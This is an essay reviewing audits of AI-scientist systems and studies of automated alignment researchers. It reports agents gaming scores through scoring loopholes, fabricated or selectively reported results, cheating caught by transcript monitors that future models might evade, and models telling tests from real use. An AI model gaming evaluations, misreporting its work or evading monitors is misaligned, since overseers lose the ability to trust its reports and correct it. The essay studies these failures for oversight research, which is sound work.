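Luo and colleagues tested a language model, so human readers might do better or worse. Human reviewers for an ICLR 2025 workshop accepted a paper by The AI Scientist v2 based on the manuscript. The paper may not have had a hidden fault, but reviewers who read only the manuscript could hardly have ruled out selection by test score, a fault the system turned out to be prone to.

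FARS offers a rough comparison between an automated reviewer that scored the papers and human reviewers who also had the artifacts. Tang and colleagues used the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which gave 165 FARS papers an average overall rating of 5.00 on a scale from 0 to 10. The human reviewers' average was 3.23 over 140 papers, counting each paper equally regardless of its number of reviews.

The integrity flags can explain only a small part of the gap of almost 1.8 points. Leaving out the 47 human reviews with a formal flag raises the average rating per review from 3.17 to only about 3.4. Most of the gap remains even where the reviewers found no violation, so people must also have been harsher about ordinary weaknesses such as narrow experiments. The whole gap therefore can't be attributed to not seeing the artifacts.

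The automated reviewer was no more generous than the human reviewers at the top of the scale. It gave only 1.8% of the papers a 6 or more, while the human reviewers gave 11.4% (16 papers) such a score. But 14 of those 16 papers had only one human reviewer, so a single 6 was enough. Of the 95 papers with at least two human reviewers, only 2 averaged a 6, about the same share as for the automated reviewer.

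The human and automated reviewers disagree mostly about the weak papers. About half of the human reviews gave a 0 or a 2. The automated reviewer must have given far fewer scores that low, because it averaged 5.00 with so few papers at 6 or above. This would be a serious problem for anyone who used it as a filter, because papers that people consider clear rejections would often look borderline.

Tang and colleagues recommend using the automated scores only to rank systems. FARS ranks first, and the 110 papers from six other systems average 2.74. But better writing might also raise a system's rank. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study, *BadScientist*, in which agents wrote papers without running real experiments, and AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of them. Some of the AI reviewers raised integrity concerns but still gave scores high enough for acceptance.

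### Do better papers have fewer hidden errors?

The fall in integrity flags from the lowest-rated to the highest-rated FARS reviews looks like good news for people who only read papers. The full breakdown is:

| Overall rating | Reviews | Reviews with an integrity flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 10 (43.5%) |
| 2 | 121 | 27 (22.3%) |
| 4 | 88 | 9 (10.2%) |
| 6 | 50 | 1 (2.0%) |

One reading is that better papers really do contain fewer integrity violations. An agent whose experiment worked has less reason to invent a result, and an agent that writes careful code may be less likely to describe it wrongly. Tang and colleagues lean toward this reading and describe integrity violations as a separate kind of failure concentrated in the weakest papers. If they are right, a reader could avoid most of these violations by ignoring the weak papers.

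Alternatively, reviewers may search good papers less. A reviewer who already distrusts a paper has a reason to go through the logs, while one who likes it may check a couple of numbers and stop. Finding a violation also lowers a paper's rating, while papers whose faults nobody found keep their good scores. Some decline would therefore appear even if every paper were equally likely to contain a fault.

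The evidence does not settle this. Reviewers reported less confidence when they gave a 6 (3.46 out of 5, on average) than when they gave a 0 (4.30), which might mean they had checked less. All 50 reviews that gave a 6 still criticized the experiments, so these reviewers were still looking for faults, but a reviewer can criticize a paper for using too few datasets without opening the logs. The sample is also small. With one flag in 50 reviews, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%.

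Even with the artifacts, reviewers seem to have missed problems, or at least disagreed about them. The 47 flags were spread over 39 papers, so at least 31 of those papers had a flag from only one reviewer. Some had only one reviewer, but if such papers drew flags at the average rate, they would account for only about 8 of the 31. That leaves more than 20 papers where another reviewer had access to the same artifacts and did not raise a flag.

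One example is the paper rated 6, 6 and 4 whose artifacts only one reviewer questioned. Analemma later chose it as one of three FARS papers to post on a public preprint server, after what Tang and colleagues call a "minimal human integrity review", which included checking that the paper was consistent with its artifacts. The research and reported results did not change. Either the reviewer's concern was mistaken or minor, or the integrity review missed a real problem.

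I put more weight on the second reading than Tang and colleagues do, because people are most likely to build on the errors that remain in highly rated papers.

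## What happened when AI agents were given alignment research?

FARS wrote 13 papers on AI safety and alignment, more than on any other topic it found for itself. It wrote seven on vision-language models and six on code generation. Reviewers checked most FARS papers against their artifacts, so these 13 could provide direct audit evidence on alignment research by an AI scientist. Tang and colleagues do not break down the ratings or integrity flags by topic, but they released all the reviews except six whose reviewers preferred not to publish them, so readers can work out most of the breakdown.

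There would be too few flags to estimate the rate among the alignment papers precisely. Reviewers covered about 84% of all FARS papers, so they probably reviewed about 11 of the 13 alignment papers. At the overall rate of 27.9%, about three of those would have an integrity flag, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 61%. The written comments would probably be more useful, because they would show whether the alignment papers have the same problems as the others.

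Two studies from Anthropic's fellowship program give a much fuller picture of agents doing alignment research. Anthropic calls these agents automated alignment researchers (AARs). In both studies, people chose the problem, built a way for the agents to score their answers, and wrote up the results, so the agents had a narrower job than FARS does.

### A weak teacher for a strong student

If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to supervise work they cannot fully judge. Researchers study a small version of this problem in which a weak model stands in for the human supervisor. The weak model labels examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model trains on those labels. Researchers hope the stronger model will use what it already knows to do better than the weak model, rather than copy its mistakes.

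In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported giving this problem to a team of agents. One of the authors is Jan Leike, who co-announced OpenAI's plan for an automated alignment researcher in 2023. They scored each method by its performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak teacher's performance, S is the student's performance after training on the teacher's labels, and C is the same student's performance after training on correct labels instead. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels. A method that gets the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student only matches its teacher, and a negative PGR means it does worse.

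The teacher and student were small open Qwen models with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, respectively. They had three tasks, each with two possible answers: judging which of two chat replies people preferred, whether a math solution was correct, and whether a piece of code was correct.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR on the chat task was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. In the example above, that increase would raise the student's accuracy from 64.6% to 79.4%. The agents worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

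The agents worked separately but shared their findings and code. Each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score. They also did worse when the researchers prescribed a workflow.

The comparison was uneven because the two researchers were adjusting existing methods and had far fewer hours. Still, it shows that a large, cheap search can beat a short human effort on this problem.

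### How much of the 0.97 carries over?

The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test set "essentially" a validation set, so the 0.97 has the same kind of selection fault as the papers by The AI Scientist v2. In the earlier example of ten equally good methods, picking the best test score added two points by luck. If the gap between W and C is 20 points, those two points add 0.1 to the PGR, which is far too little to explain the rise from 0.23 to 0.97, though an agent that submits hundreds of times can gain more from luck.

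The agents also gamed the score more directly. Some exploited accidental patterns in the data and others exploited the scoring process, which raised the PGR without solving the problem. The researchers had not predicted these shortcuts, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours. The math and coding tasks were so easy to game that the researchers ran the main search on the chat task alone.

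Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries, but any they missed would have remained. Some methods that relied on accidental patterns did well on test data chosen to differ from the training data, so that kind of test would not have exposed them. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets instead.

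Two of the methods from the chat task were then tested on math and coding, with only their settings changed. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, the latter still about double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse at coding. It relied heavily on the student's own guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code. The 0.94 is good evidence that the best method didn't just get lucky on one dataset, but neither method worked equally well on every task.

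The method was less successful in a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system, where it improved the model's score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues blame their setup, because they had asked the model for its preferences in only the simplest way and got too weak a signal.

In its summary, Anthropic describes the method used in this production trial as the agents' "most effective". But according to the technical post, the trial used a method with a PGR of 0.78, not the one that scored 0.97. A reader of the summary would think the 0.97 method had failed in production, when the researchers had not tried it there. As with many of the mismatches in papers by AI scientists, readers can find this one only by checking the summary against another source.

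Wen and colleagues could still understand the methods the agents had invented, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect the agents' methods to become harder to understand and check if people reward agents only for their scores. They think the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from coming up with ideas to designing good evaluations.

Anthropic also hopes that a weak-to-strong method that works across many subjects could let people train agents to judge fuzzy research tasks, which have no score. But people need correct labels to calculate C, and so to know whether a method has worked, and nobody has those labels for a fuzzy task. If people could have checked the second method only on chat and math, it would have looked like a success, and they would have missed the coding result.

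### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, an overlapping group studied ten problems instead of one. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents train small open models to stop misbehaving, one type of failure at a time. Each failure had three to five benchmarks on which the agents tried to improve scores, and a held-out benchmark that they never saw.

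| Failure | What the model does wrong | What is new in the held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | New dataset, with repeated pushback |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | Different family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | Model acts as an agent with tools |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for a needless advantage | Different games from the same benchmark |
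| Deception | Under pressure, states what it knows to be false | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Scenes with two people, new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | Different regulation from the same benchmark |
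| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | Text-adventure games |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Science questions |

The models had between 2 and 7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues chose a model for each failure that had plenty of room to improve. Each run then went as follows:

1. Four agents survey the research on the failure.
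2. Five AARs, running on Claude Opus 4.8, start work in parallel. Each reads the survey and the current leaderboard, chooses a method and writes a short paper about it before there are any results.
3. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects the method if the training data comes from a benchmark, from the AAR itself or from a larger model. A second monitor rejects the method if the code does something materially different from what the paper describes.
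4. The AAR trains the model for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model. Only the evaluator can read the held-out data.
6. The AARs share the result and try again, for up to 48 hours.

Several of these steps would have prevented errors found in the audits of AI scientists. The second monitor checks for the kind of mismatch that reviewers flagged in FARS papers. An AAR also can't rewrite its reasons for choosing a method after seeing the result, because the system locks the short paper first. But each run still produced about 150 scored methods, and the leader was the one with the best score. Some of its lead was probably luck, which is why the tests on new benchmarks and models matter so much.

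A method's rating on each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closes. This share is (s − b) / (1 − b), where b is the model's score before training, s is its score after training and 1 is a perfect score. A method that raises the score from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the gap.

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so for three benchmarks it is the cube root of their product. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks but only 5% on the third, the ordinary average is 55%, but the geometric mean is about 32%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall. An agent therefore can't get a good score by improving one measure of deception and ignoring the others.

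Anthropic reports in its own summary that, by this measure, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

### Did the fixes work outside the benchmarks?

For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to choose one of the leading methods for each failure, and ran two more tests on it. In one, the chosen methods still improved the held-out scores on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

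The other test was a behavioral audit with Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents a scenario and tries to draw out bad behavior over one, three or five turns. A judge scores the worst thing the tested model did, from 1 (best) to 10. The chosen method did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length. Nobody used Petri to choose these methods, so it was a proper test, though not a fully independent one, because the auditor and the judge were both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the AARs also ran on a Claude model.

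For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues also ran 100 three-turn audits on methods from different parts of the leaderboard:

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception, audit score | Prompt injection, audit score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

A middling method did about as well in the audits as the winner. In the main deception run, the agents closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks, but the winning method still averaged 5.7 in the audits. So the final benchmark gains brought little or no improvement in the behavior the benchmarks are supposed to measure. Chen and colleagues are cautious about this because they audited only four methods for each of the two failures. It is also possible that such small models cannot become much safer with 30 minutes of training.

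Another of their experiments supports a similar warning. In it, the agents could only try methods that a judge rated as sufficiently novel. On sycophancy, the resulting method scored better on the benchmark than the one from the ordinary search but worse in the audit, where it only just beat the untrained model. On power seeking, the novel method matched the ordinary one on the benchmarks and was much safer in the audits.

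The fixes also seem to have made the model worse at other tasks. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, math or ability to follow instructions. Scores for following instructions still fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check used only 200 prompts, so it would reject a method only if the score fell by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Any one of these falls could be noise, but it is unlikely that all ten are. Math scores also fell by 10 points for the reward-hacking method and 5 points for the social-bias method.

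Chen and colleagues explain in an appendix that the check rules out a collapse in abilities but does not show that they are unchanged. In the abstract of the August version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they claimed without qualification to preserve general capability. They changed this to "largely preserving" in the current abstract, which is fairer, but readers still need the appendix to know what that phrase means.

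### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose methods under the same rules. Each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The best AAR method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

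The main difference is that the people never saw a score. They submitted a written proposal, which Chen and colleagues implemented, and had no chance to revise it. The AARs could see what had failed and try something else, about 150 times. Chen and colleagues say they therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero, but the score is a geometric mean, so a zero on one benchmark makes the whole score zero. A second attempt might have fixed some of those ideas.

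A prominent chart in Anthropic's summary shows that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. The 85% is the average of the agents' final results over several runs, while the 20% is the average over all the ideas from six researchers. According to the summary, the agents' best method was 20% better than the best human proposal. Depending on whether that means percent or percentage points, the best human idea closed between 62% and 71% of the gap. The agents still did better, but by a much smaller margin, and the people had one try.

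Cost is a stronger argument for the agents. An AAR costs about $4 an hour in model usage, so running five for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the computing power for training. Chen and colleagues paid $150 an hour, so a single human idea that took the full eight hours would cost $1,200.

Giving the agents human ideas as starting points made no noticeable difference across 30 runs with a human idea and 30 without. Either way, the agents mostly settled on whatever method dominates the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used one published technique, which trains the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

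### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

The delegation plan depends on each generation of agents helping to align a more capable one. Chen and colleagues tried a version of this with Claude Sonnet 5 and an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 (a copy saved partway through training). The checkpoint had received some training with alignment-relevant data but not most of Anthropic's production alignment training.

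Sonnet 5 worked on all ten failures together, because fixing one can make another worse. It could create training data but not invent new training methods. The researchers rejected any solution that clearly worsened one of the failures, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to notice it was being tested. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8.

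That is close, but the 65% probably overstates how well the solution would do on a new test. Sonnet 5 was trying to improve its Petri score in this trial, whereas the main experiments used Petri as a fresh test. The 65% was also the best result from more than 50 tries.

The step up in capability was also small. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of what models can do, and the Opus checkpoint scores 158. This at least fits the plan, which relies on small steps.

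The winning solution used about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, but production training has to address much more than these ten failures. Chen and colleagues warn that the result does not directly apply to overall alignment.

### How often did the agents cheat?

After each run in the main experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 searched the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning, for cheating, then reviewed each suspicious transcript in full. It flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). None of the 39 was the method Chen and colleagues reported as best for its failure, and only one reached the top three on its leaderboard.

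The 2.4% rate is best read as a lower bound, because it includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. The second review can remove false alarms but can't find cheating that the first reading missed. If all 39 cases were real and the monitor caught 80% of the cheating, the true rate would be about 3%. If it caught half, the rate would be 4.9%, and if it caught a fifth, about 12%. The finding that no reported method involved cheating also depends on what this monitor caught.

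Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the misbehavior, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal it in its reasoning. Future models may not. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and an agent that did try would be harder to catch.

The monitor behind the 2.4% figure looked for agents that broke the rules. An AAR that honestly misread its own results would not have counted as cheating, nor would one that found a fix with harmful side effects nobody measured. Comparing the 2.4% with the 27.9% of FARS papers that had an integrity flag therefore doesn't show that the AARs were much more reliable.

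### What if the score is bad, or missing?

To test how much the results depend on having several benchmarks, Chen and colleagues gave one team of agents a single benchmark for prompt injection. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second benchmark the team had not seen. On a third, it did worse than the untrained model (−11.9%).

Chen and colleagues repeated this on jailbreaks with three teams, each working on a different benchmark. All three teams improved their scores on their own benchmarks. When each team's winning method was tested on three benchmarks it had not seen, the average change was close to zero. For two of the teams, the methods that raised the score most also tended to make the model refuse harmless requests, and were accepted only if nobody checked for such refusals. An agent given a poor measure to optimize can therefore fully succeed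 at improving it and still produce a useless or even harmful fix.

In the main experiments, people prevented this by choosing the benchmarks well. They read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark to confirm that it measured the intended behavior and that the model had not misunderstood the question. They also had to decide which benchmarks were different enough to be worth combining. In an early blog version of the study, Chen and colleagues wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works, although people had chosen the benchmarks. The later version refers instead to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations."

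The title also changed, from claiming that automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures in August to claiming only that they can mitigate "well-characterized" ones. I think the newer title is accurate. Both studies show that agents can make quick progress on an alignment problem when people already have a good way to score the answers. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. For those, as Chen and colleagues point out, the agents would have no score to improve.

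## Would the errors that escape paper review also escape oversight of alignment research?

Suppose an agent writes a paper concluding that its new training method makes a model honest. To test the method, the agent wrote 500 situations in which the model would benefit from lying. The model lied in 30% of them before training with this method and, averaged over three training runs, in 4% afterward.

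This study is hypothetical, but agents already do similar work, and it could go wrong in the same ways as the machine-learning papers that auditors examined. The 4% figure could be false, or the agent could have trained the model twelve times and reported only the best three runs. Even if the whole paper is accurate, the model could still lie once people use it. A laboratory with good records can catch a false figure fairly easily and hidden runs with more effort. But records can't establish whether the model will be honest in use, which is what people most want to know.

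### Four ways to check alignment research

How serious this is for alignment research as a whole depends on how people can check each kind of work.

| Kind of research | Example | How people check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work scored on a benchmark | Training a model to lie less on a fixed test | Run the test again | Whether the test measures honesty |
| Formal proof | Proving that a training method has some property | Go through each step, by hand or with software | Whether the definitions match what people mean |
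| Experiment on a proxy | Giving a small model a hidden fault and seeing whether a detector finds it | Repeat the experiment, vary it and test its predictions | Whether the result holds for the model that people care about |
| Conceptual argument | Arguing that a set of tests would catch a scheming model | Think about it and argue | Whether the argument is right |

Carlsmith divides research in a similar way, but puts mathematics and experiments together as "normal science". His division depends on what evidence a checker has, not on how hard the thinking was. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions. Research can also change category. Early proposals for using debates between AI systems to help human judges were conceptual, but researchers have since found ways to test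 some of them.

Proofs have their own row because the check on them is strong but narrow. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current models write convincing but false proofs. Software can reject these if the agent writes the proof in a formal language, but somebody first has to define honesty in symbols, and a correct proof about a poor definition is not much use.

The honesty study fits several rows of the table. The 4% is a benchmark score, the 500 situations are a proxy for real use, and any claim that the model is now safe to deploy rests partly on a conceptual argument.

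### Carlsmith's case for starting with what people can test

Carlsmith is optimistic about automating the research that people can test or prove, and thinks it would then help them automate the rest. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People have a good record of judging experimental science and mathematics, because experiments and proofs limit what experts can go on disagreeing about. Their record is much weaker in philosophy, politics and predicting the future, where they mostly have to think and argue.
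2. A lot of alignment research is experimental, and the researchers have unusually good access to what they study. They can look inside a model, change it and run the test again at computer speed. Neuroscientists can't do that with a brain.
3. People should therefore be able to judge this research about as well as they judge biology or physics.
4. Once agents can do it, they can run huge numbers of experiments on how to judge conceptual research too.

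For the last step, suppose people can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train an agent on level 1 and see how well it does on level 2, which is some evidence about how it will do on level 3. They can also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which methods of checking find them.

People also judge work by where it came from. Carlsmith's example is a detective who believes a long, consistent alibi partly because the suspect probably couldn't have made it up. Researchers similarly trust their colleagues' work because they have good evidence that their colleagues are mostly trying to get things right. They have less such evidence about an agent, but code and logs can partly make up for this by showing an auditor how the agent reached its result.

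Carlsmith asks only for agents that match the best human experts, not for error-free research. He also accepts that deciding whether such an agent is safe is partly conceptual work, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgment about risk.

### When nobody gets to correct the mistake

Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to doubt the third step. Scientists have often misjudged individual ideas, such as the aether, but science progressed because later experiments exposed the mistakes. This correction works well in physics but less well in psychology, where hypotheses are hard to test with much confidence. A field can even become less reliable for a while.

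In alignment research, a mistake may surface only once the model is deployed. If the honesty study is wrong, the laboratory might find out only when the model lies about something serious. Carlsmith also notes that a developer who botches an ordinary training run loses some time and money and can try again, but may not get a second attempt after relying on a flawed argument that a dangerous model is safe.

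This doesn't apply equally to all alignment research. Laboratories release models often, and users soon notice if a chatbot flatters them. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models tend to reveal their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. Researchers don't get this feedback on failures that appear only when a model can do serious harm.

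A lot depends on whether people can predict what will happen in dangerous cases from what happens in safe ones. Carlsmith thinks people make predictions like this all the time. For example, he can be confident that Bob wouldn't stab him with a butcher's knife, even if he has never tested this by handing Bob one. He argues that anyone who thinks experiments are inadequate has to explain why the untested case differs in a way that matters.

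That is a fair demand, but for a new model there is often a plausible explanation. Bob is similar to many people who have handled knives, while a new model may be the first with its abilities and may be able to tell a test from real use. Carlsmith's comparison with biology seems about right for claims about how today's models behave in situations that researchers can safely create. Bowkis and colleagues have the better argument when the claim is about a stronger model with real opportunities to do harm.

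### A false number

In the simplest version of the honesty study, the saved answers show that the model lied in 14% of the situations, but the agent reported 4% in the paper. Finding this error requires the saved answers, where anyone can count the lies. This check is little different for alignment research, because once the answers are labeled, counting lies is no harder than counting misclassified images.

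Three runs on 500 situations produce 1,500 answers, and the agent would probably use another model to label which of them are lies. If that model labels misleading answers as honest, the logs will match the paper but the 4% will still be wrong, so an auditor has to read some of the answers. If one answer in ten is a lie labeled honest, a random sample of 50 would contain about five of them, with only a 0.5% chance of containing none.

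A laboratory that checks papers against their artifacts should therefore rarely miss a mismatch, but it shouldn't leave the checking to the system that wrote the paper. FARS verified the numbers in its own manuscripts, and reviewers still found fabricated results. Mismatches would also escape if people read only the agents' reports, which could easily happen in the later stage of delegation that Bowkis and colleagues describe, when people act more like a funding body.

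### Twelve runs, three of them reported

Now suppose the 4% is correct for the three runs in the paper, but the agent trained the model twelve times and reported only the three best runs. The model lied in 3%, 4% and 5% of the situations in those runs, and in 20% on average in the other nine. The average over all twelve is 16%, so the method does help, but much less than the paper reports.

An auditor who receives the code and logs for the three reported runs will find that everything matches, but also needs to know about the nine unreported runs. This is why Luo and colleagues say that detecting this fault requires the complete experimental history. They also warn that their methods may not catch misuse that never shows up in the logs. The agent might have deleted the failed runs simply to save disk space, without meaning to hide anything.

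It helps to have a record that the agent doesn't write. In FARS, agents request computing power through a platform that tags each job with the part of the experiment plan it belongs to, as Tang and colleagues describe. Anyone who looked at such a record would notice twelve training jobs behind a paper that mentions three. (An agent that deliberately sabotaged research might try to defeat these records, so guarding against sabotage takes stricter checks than guarding against honest error.)

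Some kinds of selection require no extra jobs, so counting jobs won't reveal them. For example, the agent could train the model three times, look at the answers, and then decide not to count half-truths as lies. A laboratory can prevent this by making the agent choose its scoring rule before the first run and keep to it, much as Chen and colleagues made their agents write down each method before seeing a result.

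A laboratory that needs only one honest model could also keep the best of the twelve and test it on new situations. If the 3% was luck, the new test will probably show it. But if the model scored well because it learned to recognize this kind of test, it will also do well on new situations of the same kind. Picking the lowest of twelve scores makes the laboratory more likely to end up with such a model.

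Hidden selection would therefore escape an audit of the reported runs, but a careful auditor with the full history should usually find it. Even with the logs, though, the automated auditor that Luo and colleagues first tested missed a third of these cases.

A weak design, by contrast, is often visible in the paper. Any reader could see it if the agent had used 20 situations instead of 500, but to recognize that 500 situations are too similar to each other, a reader has to know what a good honesty test looks like. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, that kind of judgment required people who had spent months on the same questions. Alignment is a young field with few such experts, and they disagree about which existing research is good, so weak designs are probably more likely to escape oversight in alignment research than in ordinary machine learning.

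### From honest in tests to honest in use

Finally, suppose every number is correct and the agent reported every run. The model lies in 4% of the test situations. There are at least two explanations:

- A: the model is now honest almost everywhere.
- B: the model has learned to be honest in situations that look like tests.

Bayes' rule shows how much the result should change anyone's mind:

odds of A against B after the result = odds before × P(result | A) / P(result | B)

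If both explanations predict a score of about 4%, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. An audit can establish that the result is real, but even a perfect audit doesn't change the fraction.

A test for which A and B predict different results would help more. Researchers could disguise a test as ordinary use. Suppose an honest model would pass with probability 0.9, and a model that is honest only in tests would pass with probability 0.3, because it would usually mistake the test for ordinary use. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, a pass would raise the chance of A to 75%. But researchers have to estimate how often the disguise works on this particular model. If the model usually sees through it, the 0.3 should be 0.8, and a pass would raise the chance of A to only 53%. Experts could reasonably disagree about which figure is closer, and the logs don't contain the answer.

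Training agents to make this judgment well isn't easy either. In a similar example from Bowkis and colleagues, the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Since nobody can grade that reliably, a developer might instead train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that it learns what drives the model's behavior. The agent could become very good at these predictions without getting better at the real task, because the existing tests may not measure honesty.

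This makes faults of interpretation the most likely to escape oversight, even though they are the least hidden. The test and the conclusion are both in the paper, and reviewers do notice narrow evidence. Tang and colleagues report that reviewers complained of poor generalization across settings in 46.8% of the reviews of FARS papers. In machine learning, researchers can often settle such a complaint by trying the method on more datasets. More tests would help with the honesty study too, but none can safely recreate the situations that matter most.

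A cautious reviewer can sensibly reject the conclusion and accept only that the model lied in 4% of these situations, but the laboratory still has to decide whether to deploy the model.

### Are AI errors harder to spot than human ones?

People make all of these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents' mistakes will be harder to find. They give five reasons. One is that agents may share the same errors, which matters mainly when people combine many results. The other four apply to single results, and the audits support some of them better than others.

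Developers train models partly on what people approve of, which removes only the mistakes that people notice. On tasks where people are poor judges, this training could make the remaining mistakes increasingly convincing.

The audits support the general idea that an agent under pressure to satisfy a check may do so without fixing the problem. The AI Scientist v2 picked experiments by their test scores, and readers can't tell this from the paper. When automated reviewers criticized the experiments in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents mostly added caveats. The scores for FARS papers also fit this idea, averaging 2.46 for presentation, 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution on a scale from 1 to 4. Still, the reviewers were not fooled about the overall quality of most of these papers. None of the audits compared an agent before and after training on human approval, so they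 don't test the claim directly.

An AI agent might make mistakes that a human researcher is unlikely to make, so a reviewer might not think to look for them. For example, an agent might save an experiment in a file called `scheming_test.py`, and the model under test could infer from the name that it is being tested for scheming.

The evidence is mixed. Agent Laboratory's tendency to pick the first four benchmarks on a list would have looked ordinary in any single paper. Luo and colleagues discovered it by running the system a thousand times, reordering the list each time. In the honesty study, an agent with the same tendency might test only the first four types of lie on a list, and an audit of that one project would probably not reveal why.

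On the other hand, the most common complaints about FARS papers were too few datasets, missing comparisons and weak baselines, which are familiar to any reviewer. Tang and colleagues also found that low-rated papers differed from high-rated ones in much the same way as they do among human submissions to ICLR. Some of the strangest errors are also easy to catch. In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, an agent reported loading 2,400 rows from an empty data file, and anyone who opened the file would see that this was false.

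Agents can produce far more research than people can read, so there will be more errors in total, and reviewers will feel pressure to hurry.

The audits clearly support the claim that AI can produce papers faster than people review them. FARS finished a paper every two and a half hours on average, and after just over three weeks its reviewers hadn't got to 26 of the papers. The audits don't show whether hurried reviewers miss more errors, because these reviewers were volunteers who chose how many papers to take on.

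A much more capable agent might explain why a model is honest using concepts that no person understands. The audits don't address this possibility, because the auditors were reading fairly ordinary machine-learning papers. Wen and colleagues could also understand the methods their agents invented. If an agent did make such an argument, people could still check the numbers and test any predictions that followed from it, but they would have to take the rest on trust.

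### Do the audit findings carry over?

There are several reasons to think that audits of AI scientists are a poor guide to what would happen inside a laboratory.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. A laboratory already has both, because it runs its own agents on its own computers. It can record everything the agents do, rerun any experiment and stop them from changing the plan halfway through. On this view, the poor results from reading the paper alone are irrelevant to delegation.

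This is largely right about mismatches and hidden selection. The more relevant figure is how often an auditor with the logs and code misses flaws, which was about a fifth of the time in the published experiment. But having the logs does not guarantee that anyone reads them, and reviewers of FARS papers often disagreed about whether a paper had an integrity problem even though they had all the artifacts. Outside evaluators and governments may also have to rely on whatever the laboratory chooses to show them. Better logs also don't help establish that an AI that is honest in tests will be honest in use.

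A second objection is that human alignment research contains errors too. Without a comparable audit of human papers, we can't say that delegation would make things worse. It might even make them better, since a laboratory can require an agent to keep a full record of its abandoned experiments. And if people can't recognize good alignment research, they couldn't solve alignment without AI either.

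Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has these errors. But a laboratory deciding whether to deploy a model needs to know how likely the evidence is to be wrong, even if people might have made the same errors. Delegation also removes some existing protection, because researchers know their colleagues and human research arrives slowly enough for others to read and argue about it.

The audited systems also used older models. When Luo and colleagues tested The AI Scientist v2, they used OpenAI's o3-mini to write the code, after Claude 3.5 Sonnet became unavailable in August 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then.

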